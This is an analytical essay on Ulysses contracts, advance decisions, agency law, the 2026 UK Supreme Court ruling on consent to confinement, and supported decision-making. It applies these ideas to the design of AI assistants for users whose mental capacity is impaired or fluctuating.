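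### Self-binding directives for bipolar disorder

A self-binding directive is a psychiatric advance directive for people who expect to recover and then fall ill again. In it, a person asks others to override her objections during a later episode of illness. These documents are also called Ulysses contracts, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas for release while he listened to the Sirens.

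The Netherlands has had a law on such directives since 2008. Under the current Act, published on the Dutch government's official publications site, Officiële Bekendmakingen, a person aged 16 or over writes the directive with the clinician responsible for her care. It describes the circumstances in which she must receive compulsory care, the treatments she accepts and their maximum duration, and when the treatment must end. It also gives an expiry date and names relatives for the clinicians to contact. An independent doctor or another approved expert certifies that she has the capacity to make the directive. Then she, her clinician and the hospital's medical director sign it.

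van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, interviewed 7 people who had such directives, 13 professionals and a policy expert. One patient's directive called for immediate admission and medication if she developed manic symptoms or stopped taking her medicine. Another interviewee valued hers because she never became dangerous enough to meet the ordinary criteria for compulsory care, and so could not otherwise have got help in time.

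Even after the symptoms appear, a second, independent psychiatrist has to review the case and a judge has to authorise the treatment before the directive takes effect (Gloeckler, Scholten and Biller-Andorno, 2025, *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making*). *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues, 2023) found that this procedure can take more than four weeks. A person can become severely manic within days, so the delay can defeat the directive's main purpose. Very few people in the Netherlands have such a directive.

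Other countries give people less power to bind themselves. In Germany, people can consent to treatment in advance, but they can't set their own conditions for compulsory treatment. England and Wales have no specific law on self-binding directives, though a person can ask in advance for a mental health assessment when certain symptoms appear.

### Whether patients want them

Gergel, Das and colleagues ran the largest survey, reported in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (2021). They asked people on the mailing list of the charity Bipolar UK whether it was a good idea for a person's care plan to apply "even if they no longer agree with it during an episode of illness". Of the 932 respondents with bipolar disorder, 719 (77 per cent) thought it definitely or probably was, 120 were neutral and 90 thought it was not.

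Gergel and colleagues then analysed the reasons that 565 of these people gave. The table shows how many people in each group gave each kind of reason, and a person could give several.

| Reason | In favour (463) | Ambivalent (37) | Against (65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illness distorts my thinking | 411 | 8 | 8 |
| My thinking when ill is still valid | 7 | 5 | 26 |
| Practical benefits, such as a lower risk of suicide | 58 | 2 | 1 |
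| Gains in rights, empowerment or autonomy | 36 | 1 | 0 |
| Practical problems in writing or using a directive | 63 | 36 | 33 |
| Practical harms, such as hampering clinicians' decisions | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| Harm to rights, respect or autonomy | 1 | 7 | 26 |

Supporters mostly described episodes in which they became, as several put it, a different person. One wrote that after each episode she felt grateful not to have killed herself, and that she did not want anyone to listen to her when she was unwell. One opponent said mania made them happy and productive, and feared psychiatrists would press them to sign up for hospital treatment. Another wrote that they had the right to make bad decisions "even when I'm mad".

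The survey is good evidence that many people with bipolar disorder want such directives, but the true level of support may be lower than 77 per cent. Only 5.6 per cent of the people on the mailing list completed a questionnaire. The question began with the claim that "some people think" self-binding statements are a good idea, and it did not mention force. But many respondents had relevant experience. Of the 565 who gave reasons, 352 had been in hospital for their mental health and 193 had been compulsorily detained.

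### Objections and safeguards

The most serious objection is that clinicians might use a directive too early. A directive is meant to get the person treated at the first signs of illness, when she may still have the capacity to refuse. Some scholars would allow clinicians to enforce a directive regardless of her capacity, but most of the people surveyed seemed to assume that it should apply only once illness had impaired her capacity. Requiring an independent psychiatrist and a judge addresses this objection but delays treatment. Van Melle and colleagues favour a faster procedure, in which a trusted person and the treating psychiatrist apply jointly and a judge hears the patient and decides within 24 hours.

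It can also be hard to tell when the conditions of a directive are met. One of the people van Melle and colleagues interviewed had written that "a bit of excitement" was acceptable, and found it hard to say where that ended and mild mania began. Another said that when she was getting ill, her sister phoned to warn the clinicians, who replied that they had seen the patient the day before and nothing was wrong. Within weeks it was clear that the sister had been right. A directive would be easier to apply if it named specific signs and a person who has seen them before.

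A relative or clinician might also pressure someone into signing a directive. Scholten and colleagues suggest involving a trusted person or a neutral party, such as a peer support worker, in writing it. The neutral party seems safer, because a trusted relative may be the source of the pressure. Directives can also go out of date. An expiry date helps, as does a review after each episode. One patient said that every episode had taught her something to add to her directive.

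It is harder for a procedure to address the objection that nobody should be able to sign away her future right to change her mind. Van Melle and colleagues found that patients and professionals tended not to raise this objection, and took this to suggest that it does not apply in practice. That conclusion is too strong, because they interviewed people who had chosen to have a directive or to help write one. In the British survey, 26 of the 65 opponents who gave reasons raised concerns of this kind. The best reply to the objection is that nobody has to make a directive, and that a person without one may still receive compulsory treatment on terms she had no part in setting.

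### Who may revoke an earlier decision, and when

In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* allows adults to refuse specified medical treatment in advance, and doctors must respect a valid refusal that applies to the situation. Adults can withdraw a refusal at any time while they have the capacity to do so, simply by saying so, but a refusal of life-sustaining treatment must be written, signed and witnessed. It is sensible to make withdrawing easier than refusing, because someone treated by mistake can usually refuse again, while someone left untreated by mistake may die.

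The Act also invalidates an advance decision if the person has done anything else "clearly inconsistent" with it remaining her fixed decision. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* give the example of a Jehovah's Witness who has changed her religion. The provision on inconsistent conduct does not mention capacity, although the provision on withdrawal does. *Advance decisions, dementia and subsequent inconsistent behaviour* (Christie, 2019) called for the law to be clearer about this.

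The Court of Protection has since ruled on this question in *Re PW* (2021), which concerned a Jehovah's Witness who had refused blood transfusions in advance but, after losing capacity, sometimes said that she would accept one (Kitzinger, 2025). Mr Justice Poole held that a person's conduct after losing capacity can invalidate an advance refusal. What the woman said could therefore help to invalidate her refusal, even though she could no longer withdraw it. Dworkin would have objected, at least if she was likely to recover. The ruling makes it harder to be sure that an advance refusal will remain valid, because people with dementia often say inconsistent things.

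Ruck Keene (2026), in *Advance Decisions*, argues that a person has capacity to make an advance decision only if she understands that it may bind her doctors even if she later indicates that she doesn't want it to. A case that Kitzinger observed in November 2025 shows that a signed document can misrepresent a person's wishes. A 90-year-old woman with dementia had signed a document refusing hospital treatment even at the risk of her life. According to her daughter, a nurse from a charity had filled in the form, and the woman would not let the nurse read it back because she wanted the nurse to leave. When the daughter asked what should happen if she had a stroke, her mother told her to do what she liked. The judge ruled that the document was invalid and had not reflected the woman's wishes even when she signed it.

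Legal Action Group notes that doctors may continue life-sustaining treatment while a court resolves such a dispute. Continuing treatment keeps both outcomes possible, as does an assistant's pause before the commit point.

A lasting power of attorney, which appoints someone to make decisions on a person's behalf, is harder to revoke because the person who made it, the donor, can do so only while she has capacity. According to the government's guide *When a lasting power of attorney ends*, she does this by sending the original document and a written deed of revocation to the Office of the Public Guardian. Iain Managhan's *Mental Capacity Act 2005: A balancing act* discusses a woman who could understand and remember the relevant information and communicate her decision to revoke, but lacked capacity to make that decision because she could not use the information. If a donor who lacks capacity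 tries to dismiss her attorney, the attorney therefore stays in place, although the court can remove one who acts against her interests.

Revoking a Dutch self-binding directive requires meeting the same conditions as making one, including a fresh certificate of capacity. A person who could easily cancel the directive would do so just when it was meant to apply, which would defeat its purpose. German law, by contrast, sets no formal requirements for revoking ordinary advance directives. Gloeckler and colleagues think this makes sense because the typical directive refuses treatment, so revoking it lets the person receive care.

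Together, these rules suggest that revocation should be easy when wrongly keeping the earlier instruction would do more lasting harm than wrongly dropping it. The designer's spending rule should be harder to revoke, because she may spend years paying off the debt if the assistant wrongly drops the rule, whereas wrongly keeping it makes her wait for a camera.

### When the principal loses capacity

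Besides refusing a purchase, an assistant might pay the designer's rent and order her groceries under permission she gave months ago. The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, has long addressed what happens to such permission when the principal, the person who gave it, loses capacity.

Under the traditional English rule, an agent's authority ends when the person who gave it loses mental capacity, even if the agent doesn't know. In *Yonge v Toynbee* (1910), a man had instructed solicitors to defend him against a threatened lawsuit. Before the case began, he was certified of unsound mind. His solicitors did not find out for months and carried on defending him. The Court of Appeal struck out the steps they had taken and made them pay the other side's costs. It held that by acting for him they had implicitly promised that they had his authority, and that their good faith was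 no defence.

The rule protected the opponent, who had even less chance of discovering the client's condition than his solicitors did. But it would poorly suit an assistant that handles hundreds of small transactions. The designer might lose and regain capacity several times in a month, and the assistant could not reliably tell which of its payments were authorised.

By contrast, under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, a principal's loss of capacity ends the agent's authority only once the agent has notice that the loss is permanent or that a court has found the principal to lack capacity. A manic episode would usually meet neither condition. The assistant could therefore keep paying the rent, but the rule would not stop it from buying the cameras.

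Under either rule, an ordinary power of attorney can end when the principal needs it most. According to MyLawyer's *How to revoke a power of attorney*, a general power in England still ends automatically when the donor loses capacity. Legislators therefore created powers that survive the loss of capacity. In the United States these are called durable powers of attorney. Under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act (2006), a model law that many states have adopted, a power is durable unless the document provides otherwise. The English equivalent was the enduring power of attorney until the lasting power of attorney replaced it in 2007.

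An AI assistant can't hold a lasting power of attorney, because English law allows only an adult or, for financial matters, a trust corporation to be an attorney. A human attorney could still use an assistant to carry out tasks. Companies could also borrow the main idea of a durable power of attorney by letting users specify in advance which permissions should continue if they lose capacity. The designer might want her rent payments to continue during an episode and her trading account to be suspended.

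### An AI proxy for resuscitation decisions

Researchers in Singapore have tested whether people would trust an AI system to speak for them after they lose capacity. For *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2026) built a prototype called ACPAgent with OpenAI's GPT-4o and ran four workshops with 15 people aged 41 to 68. Six participants could not name anyone they trusted to act as their proxy.

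Each participant told ACPAgent their preferences and then considered five scenarios in which their heart might stop. In the first, they had a treatable infection. In the others, they had incurable cancer, were bedbound after chemotherapy, needed costly nursing home care, or had only weeks to live while their relatives argued about what to do. In each scenario, the participant and ACPAgent had to decide whether doctors should attempt resuscitation.

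They agreed 86.7 per cent of the time. Sim and colleagues call this surprising, and cite earlier research in which human proxies misjudged patients' wishes in about a third of cases. But the two figures come from different people and different questions, so they don't show that ACPAgent was better than a spouse would be. The participants had also just told ACPAgent what they wanted, whereas a real proxy may have to rely on a conversation from ten years ago.

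Participants disagreed about how much authority such a system should have. Some wanted it only to prompt reflection or teach them about their options. Others imagined it defending their wishes in a family dispute, or deciding for them, subject to a human's approval. Sim and colleagues favour an advocate that learns a person's values over time and speaks for them but leaves the decision to humans.

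An AI proxy's agreement with a healthy participant can't settle whether a person's earlier or present wishes should prevail. If a proxy had learned only from the Dutch woman's first directive, it might have asked for euthanasia when she entered the nursing home. If it had kept learning from her until the end, it might have repeated "not now". A system that adapts to its user will gradually come to represent the person she has become, unless its designers keep a separate record of what she wanted while she had capacity. The system should show the decision-makers both her earlier and her present wishes, with dates, and leave them to resolve the conflict.

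### A user who orders her assistant to forget a rule

If the designer's assistant follows her latest message, it will order the cameras. She wrote the rule because she expected to send such a message, so following the message would make the rule useless. But if the assistant treats the rule as permanent, she can never revoke it, even when she is well.

Under English law, the answer would depend on whether she had capacity when she cancelled the rule, and the presumption would be that she did. A few lines of text give the assistant little basis for rebutting that presumption. She might write "I've never felt better" because she is manic or because she has just come back from a good holiday.

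She can avoid most of this problem by telling the assistant to hold every purchase over £500 for three days, rather than asking it to detect mania. She would also tell it to wait three days before applying any cancellation of the rule. When she writes "forget that rule", the assistant would acknowledge the request, tell her when it will take effect, and keep the camera order on hold until then. It wouldn't have to tell her that she seems ill. This keeps the Dutch principle that cancelling should be as deliberate as signing up, without requiring a doctor's certificate.

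The rule would also delay purchases she makes when she is well. If she makes 24 large purchases a year and 4 of them fall during manic episodes, the rule would delay 20 sensible purchases to catch those 4. She might accept that, or exempt her rent and regular suppliers. Many manic episodes also last longer than three days, so she could choose a longer delay or require the agreement of someone she has named in advance.

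Some of her objections should count immediately. If her boiler breaks in January and the repair costs £900, the assistant has reason to think the rule was never meant for this purchase. English law makes a similar allowance for circumstances that the person did not anticipate and that would have affected her decision. But a manic user may give many persuasive reasons, so it is safer for her to list exceptions, such as urgent repairs and medicine, when she sets up the rule. Requests to tighten the rule or cancel a purchase can take effect straight away.

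The assistant should explain all this before she agrees to the rule, including that the rule will still apply if she later orders the assistant to ignore it. It should then ask her to describe the rule in her own words, so that she doesn't end up like the woman who signed a form to get a nurse out of her house. The software also has to store the rule where a chat message can't delete it, because the rule can't protect her if "forget that rule" erases the assistant's only record of it.

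A rule like this needs fewer safeguards than a directive that has someone admitted to hospital, because the assistant is only withholding its own help. The designer can still buy the cameras herself. If she had also let the assistant lock her bank cards, it would have much more power over her, and she should have a quick way to get a human to review its decision.

Once the episode is over, the assistant can ask her whether she is glad it held the order. If she says she was well all along and lost a commission because she had no camera, she should raise the limit or drop the rule.

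## Wishes and supported decisions of people who lack legal capacity

Unlike the designer, who will recover from her mania, many people with dementia or a severe learning disability will never be able to make certain decisions themselves. They may still have strong views about where they live and who looks after them. In June 2026, the UK Supreme Court changed how much those views count in law when carers confine someone.

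### The Supreme Court's ruling on confinement

Under Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a state may deprive a person of liberty only through a legal procedure, and she is entitled to a speedy court review. Care homes often lock their doors and watch residents closely, so British judges have had to decide when this deprives a resident of liberty. In *Cheshire West* (2014), a majority of the Supreme Court adopted an "acid test" of whether the person was under continuous supervision and control and not free to leave. If she was, and she lacked the capacity to decide where to live, the home needed formal authorisation to keep her there, however happy she seemed. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty*, applications for authorisation then rose dramatically.

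Northern Ireland's health minister later proposed a code of practice under which people without that capacity could consent to their confinement by expressing their wishes and feelings. The Attorney General for Northern Ireland asked the UK Supreme Court whether the code would breach Article 5. In *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026 UKSC 16), seven judges unanimously held that it would not, and they overruled *Cheshire West*.

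"Valid consent" under Article 5 now requires much less than decision-making capacity. A person can give it if she is aware of her surroundings, has a basic understanding of her living arrangements and shows that she accepts them. She doesn't have to weigh them against the alternatives. If the arrangements are restrictive enough and she shows that she is unhappy, she is usually deprived of her liberty. If there is serious doubt about her attitude, nobody should infer consent.

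The judges also replaced the acid test with an assessment of all the circumstances. These include the type, length, effects and purpose of the restrictions, how staff impose them, how normal the home is, and how closely the situation resembles a prison cell. A resident's lack of objection can therefore be evidence both that she consents and that she isn't confined.

*The Attorney General for Northern Ireland's Reference (Deprivation of Liberty)* (Kelly, Butler-Cole and Ruck Keene, 2026) describes how the court applied this to two people from the 2014 case, known as MIG and MEG. MIG lived in a Shared Lives placement, in which a carer takes someone into an ordinary household. She seemed happy there, and the judges thought her life was very far from imprisonment. MEG lived in a small NHS home, where she took tranquillisers and had outbursts, and staff sometimes physically restrained her. The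 judges held that she had validly consented too, because she showed no wish to leave or to go out alone, and the medication did not seem to have stopped her from forming a view.

The conclusion about MEG is hard to reconcile with the rule on serious doubt. An outburst might be about a lost jumper or about having to live in the home. The judges relied on the facts of a case decided twelve years earlier. Someone who had visited MEG several times and seen what set off her outbursts would have had a better basis for deciding.

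### The charities' objections

Mind's *'The biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation'* (2026) gives the reaction of three charities that intervened in the case: Mind, Mencap and the National Autistic Society. Under the old test, people found to be deprived of liberty got regular independent checks, an advocate and automatic access to legal aid. The charities expect most of these people to lose those protections. They fear that a home could lock in and sedate an autistic resident, and that the law would treat her silence as consent.

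Their barrister, Oliver Lewis, also worried in the International Bar Association's *UK Supreme Court judgment prompts alarm and concern for vulnerable people* that staff might misread someone who doesn't speak, and that a resident might say she is content because she depends on her carers and is afraid of them.

The court had considered much of this. It accepted that some people's feelings are very hard to discover, but thought this was no reason to ignore everybody's. Local Government Lawyer reports that the judges held that ignoring everybody's feelings would create an "arbitrary threshold" and could lead to needless intrusion into the lives of people who can say what they want. They also thought *Cheshire West* had stretched the meaning of "deprivation of liberty" to secure safeguards that other laws could provide. They said compliance may carry less weight when a person is taking medication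 that could suppress her objections, so the charities' example of the sedated resident overstates what the ruling allows.

The court gives a good reason for taking wishes into account but says less about who should find out what they are. Under the old test, a home had to seek authorisation for every resident who met it, and the assessor came from outside. Now the home's own staff may be the first to judge whether a resident is content. A resident they wrongly judge to be content loses the independent assessment that might have revealed the mistake, while one they wrongly think objects gets an unnecessary visit from an assessor. Ordinary care reviews and inspections continue, but they don't replace automatic access to legal aid.

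Government guidance, *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026), reduces this risk somewhat, but only if staff notice a reason for doubt. It tells them to refer a case if they are unsure whether the person objects, or if the person seems content on some days and not on others. Signs of objection include trying to leave and pushing staff away. Staff should ask themselves how they know what the person understands and wants, which may take several visits and conversations with the person's family. They should also consider whether the person is afraid of the consequences of complaining or doesn't want to be a burden.

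*The Discipline of Reasons* (Wells, 2026) objects that the court arguably permitted a breach of Magna Carta's guarantee that nobody shall be detained except by the law of the land. But this assumes that a contented resident is detained, which the judges disputed.

Objections still matter under the new test. *P's objections to early evening curfew are "compelling" evidence* (Promoting Open Justice in the Court of Protection, 2026) describes an October case in which a person's objections to a curfew helped to show a deprivation of liberty. The observer who wrote it found the case more informative than most, but still had questions about how judges are reaching these decisions.

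### Why contentment does not authorise treatment or payments

The ruling concerns confinement. England's care regulator, the CQC (2026), told providers that the new definition of valid consent does not apply to consent to care or treatment, which the ordinary rules on capacity and best interests still govern. A resident may therefore validly accept living in a care home even though she lacks the capacity to consent to an operation.

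The difference makes sense because a person experiences the place she lives in every day and can show whether she likes it, but she can't judge the consequences of an operation by how she feels now, so she has to understand them in advance. A large payment is more like the operation. The woman who asked her assistant to wire her savings may be cheerful about it, but the assistant can't tell from that whether she knows who will receive the money.

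An assistant's continuing services are closer to a living arrangement. Suppose a man with dementia has a phone assistant that shares his location with his daughter. If he knows that she can see where he is and says he likes it, that is a good reason to leave the setting on, even if he couldn't explain how the data might be misused. If he starts leaving his phone in a drawer whenever he goes out, he may be forgetting it or objecting. The assistant can't tell which, but it can ask him when he gets home. This is only an analogy, because the Supreme Court was interpreting a human rights treaty and wasn't considering apps like this one. The rule against inferring consent when there is serious doubt would still be sensible for the developer to adopt.

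### Research participants who object

English law gives even more weight to objections in research. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* allows some research on people who can't consent to it, but section 33 forbids researchers to do anything to which a participant "appears to object", whether by resisting or in some other way. They must also withdraw her "without delay" if she indicates in any way that she wants to leave the project. Neither rule requires anyone to establish that she understands what she is refusing.

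There are two exceptions. Researchers may continue with something a participant objects to if it is meant to protect her from harm or to reduce pain or discomfort. If she leaves the study, they may also continue treatment she has been receiving in it if they have reasonable grounds to believe that stopping would pose a significant risk to her health, but the rest of her participation ends. The Health Research Authority's *Mental Capacity Act* notes that the Act's research provisions do not cover clinical trials of medicines.

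The rule demands far less of the objector than the Georgia test, under which a patient had to show a clear and rational mind. One reason is that a patient who stops a medical procedure may lose something she needs, whereas research serves other people at least in part. The Act requires researchers to assume that the participant's interests outweigh those of science and society. Researchers who mistake a grimace for an objection lose some data, but if they mistake an objection for a grimace, they use someone against her will.

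Companies that test their assistants on people with dementia could follow the same rule. Suppose a memory clinic is trying out an assistant that reminds a woman to take her insulin and records their conversations for analysis. She pushes the tablet away and says "no more of this". The assistant should stop recording and tell the clinic that she appears to want to leave the trial. But if she has no other way of remembering her insulin, the reminders should continue until someone has arranged a replacement. The company should build the recording and the reminders to switch off separately, because otherwise it would have to either ignore her objection or put her health at risk.

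### Article 12 and the case against capacity tests

English law still lets other people make many decisions for someone who fails a capacity test. A UN committee thinks this is wrong in principle. Article 12 of the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities guarantees disabled people equal recognition before the law, including legal capacity. Legal capacity is a person's standing to hold rights and exercise them, for example by signing a contract or refusing an operation. It differs from decision-making capacity, which is the ability to make decisions, but most legal systems restrict a person's legal capacity when she lacks that ability.

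The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities' *General comment No. 1 (2014)* rejects making legal capacity depend on decision-making ability. It says an impairment "must never be grounds for denying legal capacity" (reproduced in the Carter Center's *General Comment No. 1 on Equal Recognition Before the Law*). The committee objects to tests of decision-making ability because states apply them to disabled people in a discriminatory way, and because the tests presume that an assessor can know what is happening in someone's mind. It wants states to replace substituted decision-making, in which someone else decides, with supported decision-making. If serious efforts fail to establish what a person wants, others should act on the best interpretation of her will and preferences instead of her best interests. The Harvard Law School Project on Disability's *Mental Health, Human Rights,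 and Legal Capacity* (2022) describes the result as universal legal capacity.

The committee's doubt about assessors has some support, since doctors often disagree about people whose abilities are borderline. But they tend to agree about clear cases, so their disagreement is a better argument for caution in borderline cases than for abolishing capacity tests.

Many psychiatrists think that the committee went too far. *Reversing hard won victories in the name of human rights* (Freeman, Kolappa and colleagues, 2015) argues that the committee's reading of Article 12 threatens other rights of people with mental disabilities, including their rights to health and to life. In a position statement, the World Psychiatric Association cites this article and one by Appelbaum, and points out that legal mechanisms generally exist to admit people to hospital without their consent when a severe mental disorder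 may make them a substantial danger to themselves or others.

Suppose a woman who has always wanted to live stops eating because she believes her family is poisoning her food. Her supporters can explain that the food is safe, taste it in front of her, or let her cook for herself, and any of these might work. If none does, they have to choose between her lifelong wish to live and her present wish not to eat. Feeding her because of her earlier wishes may be right, but it is hard to see how that differs from deciding for her. The committee's standard still improves on the best-interests standard in one respect, because it requires her supporters to look for her own reasons, which would matter a great deal if she were a Jehovah's Witness refusing blood.

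The barrister Laura Davidson accepts the goal of ending psychiatric coercion but doubts that states can reach it in one step. In *A Key, Not a Straitjacket* (2020), she proposes interim laws that fall short of full compliance but set deadlines for achieving it, and she asks the committee to permit this gradual approach, however reluctantly. States might be more willing to pass such laws than to abolish all coercion at once, but an interim law can easily become permanent if nobody enforces the deadlines.

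The Supreme Court and the UN committee both give weight to the wishes of people who would fail a capacity test. The committee wants those wishes to limit what others may do to a person, while the Supreme Court also accepts them as evidence that a confined person doesn't need the safeguards of Article 5. An assistant that respects a confused user's wishes should still be careful about treating her agreement as a reason to remove a protection.

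### Ireland's tiers of support

Ireland's Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act 2015, in force since April 2023, replaced the system of making adults wards of court. It provides three levels of help, intended as a middle ground between leaving people to cope alone and deciding for them.

| Supporter | Who decides | How the arrangement begins |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-making assistant | The person, with help to get information, understand it and express a choice | A written agreement |
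| Co-decision-maker | The person and the co-decision-maker together | A written agreement, which they must register |
| Decision-making representative | The representative, on matters the court specifies | A court order |

A co-decision-maker must follow the person's wishes unless doing so would foreseeably cause serious harm to her or someone else. A representative must follow her will and preferences as far as practicable. The Act keeps a test of decision-making capacity and allows a representative to decide for her, so it falls short of what the UN committee wants.

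Only adults can hold these roles, but the decision-making assistant is a useful example for an AI assistant to follow. A decision-making assistant may find out what a care home costs, explain it and help the person write to the manager, but may not decide that the person will move there. The language models tested on Turkish guardianship cases did worst when the right answer was an intermediate measure. A model that classifies people only as capable or incapable would overlook the kinds of help that Irish law makes available.

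There is little evidence about how well supported decision-making works, despite its popularity among reformers. In 2013 the American law professor Nina Kohn and two colleagues looked for research on how it operates in practice and found almost none. Pilot schemes have tended to follow small groups of volunteers and ask whether they feel more confident or in control. Their answers can show whether they like the help, but not whether supporters pressured them or whether the volunteers would have chosen differently alone. Volunteers who already have a trusted friend are also probably the easiest people to support.

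### How AI systems treat users with cognitive impairment

Some AI systems already offer support of this kind. *Balancing Safety and Autonomy* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 45 people aged 60 or over with cognitive impairment who used medical question-and-answer systems, health apps, memory training or companion chatbots. Doctors had classed 22 as mildly, 12 as moderately and 11 as severely impaired. The researchers interviewed 31 of them for 35 to 55 minutes each. Caregivers, who were either doctors or relatives, described how the other 14 used the systems.

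Three researchers coded the transcripts line by line and grouped the codes into five mechanisms. The table gives an example of each mechanism and a complaint or difficulty that users described.

| Mechanism | Example | Complaint or difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting what the AI says | It would not tell a man what was causing his dizziness, and advised him to contact a doctor | One user wanted only a general idea |
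| Requiring another person's involvement | A man could not change the time of a reminder without a second person's face scan | Another man felt that everything needed someone else's approval |
| Prompting the user to think | It asked a man whether he had opened a certain drawer, until he remembered where his medicine was | The questions continued when a user was tired |
| Limiting the relationship | It stopped chatting and suggested doing something else | One user found it more convenient to talk to than other people |
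| Giving warnings and controls | It announced that it was recording | One user didn't know what that meant and felt uneasy |

Some people welcomed these measures. The man who asked about his dizziness trusted the system more because it didn't present a guess as the cause. But almost everyone with mild impairment also described conflicts between safety and autonomy. One woman called the accessibility features "big barriers" because tasks she could once do alone now took many steps and involved other people.

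In the reminder case, the safeguard was badly suited to the decision. A man with mild impairment can probably decide whether he wants a reminder at eight or nine. If the reminder was for medicine he had to take at a fixed time, the app could have asked him about that. By requiring a relative to show their face instead, the app treated his diagnosis as proof that he couldn't choose, which the English presumption of capacity forbids.

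### How decisions moved to caregivers

When a user deals with an AI through a caregiver, the user may end up carrying out someone else's decision. One man's system told him not to decide by himself and to show its answer to his daughter. He handed her his phone, and "after she read it, she told me what to do". A caregiver of a more impaired man told researchers that "we basically click for him, and he just follows". In other cases, a doctor or relative checked the AI's suggestion and passed on only the version they approved.

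This can protect people, since a doctor may catch a dangerous suggestion and someone who can't follow a menu may still benefit from the result. But the systems often moved the decision further from the person than they needed to. The daughter could have explained the answer to her father and asked what he wanted. Under Irish law, that is the role of a decision-making assistant. Deciding for him is the role of a representative, which requires a court order, but here a line of text on a phone gave the daughter that role.

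Meng and colleagues found that complaints almost disappeared among people with severe impairment, but they do not take this as a sign that the design suited these people. This group used AI less often and for simpler purposes, and caregivers had taken over the difficult steps. Some may have adjusted their expectations. One man with moderate impairment said that limited information would once have made him quite angry but was now "just right for me". Others may have lost the ability to notice a restriction or object to it.

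The Supreme Court faced the same difficulty when it allowed a lack of objection to count towards consent. A resident who never complains may be content, may have given up, or may no longer be able to form a complaint. Meng and colleagues found all three explanations plausible, and most of their evidence about severely impaired people came from the caregivers who had gained control. They therefore recommend asking people about their preferences while their impairment is still mild. A developer that judged its product by caregivers' satisfaction could wrongly conclude that it works best for the users who have the least say in it.

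The study can't show how much harm the safeguards prevented, because it relied on people's recollections and had no comparison group. The participants came from particular clinics and hospitals, and families elsewhere may divide decisions differently. The researchers also didn't assess anyone's capacity for the decisions the systems took away. The interviews are good evidence that capable people can find protective features humiliating, but they don't show how common this is.

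Meng and colleagues suggest that an AI system could adjust its safeguards, for example by relaxing them when a user shows sound judgment, or by responding to slow replies and signs of frustration. Adjusting to tiredness seems sensible if it only means asking fewer questions. Letting slow replies trigger a call to a relative would be riskier, because that would amount to assessing the user's capacity without their knowledge. Their other proposal is safer. The system would tell users which decisions need someone else's involvement and why, and let them mark the ones they want to keep for themselves.

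### Language models that explain consent

The ethicists Jemima Allen, Neil Levy and Dominic Wilkinson make the most detailed case for using language models to support medical decisions, in *Empowering Patient Autonomy*. They observe that nobody makes important decisions alone. People buying a house, for example, consult websites, friends and a solicitor, and this advice makes the choice more their own. Allen and colleagues call this help scaffolding and think patients get too little of it when consent rests on one conversation with a doctor.

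A proposed consent process has four stages. The doctor first talks to the patient about her goals and values. The patient then discusses the treatment with a clinically validated AI system, at home and for as long as she likes. The system sends the doctor a report of her questions and anything she seems not to have understood. Finally, the doctor goes over those points with her and confirms her consent.

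Patients often keep questions to themselves because they think them trivial or don't want to waste the doctor's time, and they may not have that worry with an AI assistant. Some might also find it easier to refuse treatment when no doctor is waiting for an answer. An assistant could help a patient work out what "quality of life" means to her or prepare to talk to her family. Developers can also inspect how an assistant presents risks across thousands of conversations, which nobody can do for a surgeon.

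Patients may click through the conversation with the model as they do with terms and conditions, or trust its judgment over their own. A company might design the model to favour profitable treatments, or the model might pick up that bias from medical literature. Allen and colleagues respond that drug companies and payment systems also influence doctors. That is true, but a widely used model would spread its bias much further than one doctor could.

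The model could also subtly shape the values it is supposed to clarify. Repeatedly asking a patient how much pain she would accept for another year of life suggests that she should decide on that basis, when she might have been thinking about whether she could stay at home.

Good support is hard to distinguish from steering by looking at results. If patients who used the model chose surgery more often than those who didn't, the model might have pushed them towards it or helped them understand why it suited them. Allen and colleagues therefore suggest looking at how people decided. They would check whether a patient's choice fits the values she expressed earlier, whether it stays the same when she reconsiders, and whether she can explain it in her own terms. They would also test what she remembers and ask her whether the decision felt like her own.

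These measures would not detect a model that had changed the patient's values, because her choice would fit her new values. She might also remember the model's arguments well and repeat them as her own. The best protection in the proposal is the conversation with the doctor, provided that the doctor writes down what the patient cares about before she talks to the model. Allen and colleagues also count more frequent choice of complex treatments as a possible sign of good support. This seems a poor measure, since a company that sells complex treatments would also want patients to choose them more often.

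All of these arguments still need to be tested in trials. A useful trial would compare a conversation with the model to an equally long one with a nurse, include people with borderline capacity, and record what participants wanted before anyone helped them.

### Support in practice, and how it turns into steering

Suppose an 80-year-old man with moderate dementia lives alone. His son wants him to move into a care home, and a social worker is coming on Friday to discuss it. On Tuesday the man asks his AI assistant, "Do I have to go?"

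The assistant first tells him that nobody has decided yet and that the social worker wants to hear what he thinks. Before it says anything about the care home, it asks what he likes about living in his flat and what he finds difficult. It then describes staying and moving one at a time, in short sentences and in equal detail, including the help he could have at home. It asks him to say in his own words what each would be like. If he gets tired, it stops and offers to continue in the morning, when his answers may be clearer.

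He says he would miss the garden, was frightened when he fell in March, and doesn't want to share a bathroom. The assistant offers to put this in a note for the social worker. It uses his words and dates, reads the note back and changes whatever he wants changed. It also asks whether he would like anyone with him on Friday. It is the social worker's job to assess whether he has the capacity to choose where to live. The note will be useful even if he lacks it, because anyone who decides for him will still have to consider his wishes.

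Small changes would turn this help into steering. The assistant might begin with statistics about falls, so that every later question seems to be about safety. It might summarise his remarks as "worried about falling, open to moving", which leaves out the garden and the bathroom. Or it might accept "yes" at once but follow each "no" with another explanation.

People who are tired or forgetful are particularly likely to agree to something if they are asked repeatedly. Suppose a man wants to stay in his flat, but each time someone asks him to agree to move, there is a one in five chance that he says yes out of weariness or confusion. If the chance is the same every time, an assistant that asks five times will get at least one yes with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. If it then stops asking and reports that he has agreed, it will be reporting consent that its own repeated questions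 produced. It should report all five answers or, preferably, ask only twice, on different days, and report both answers.

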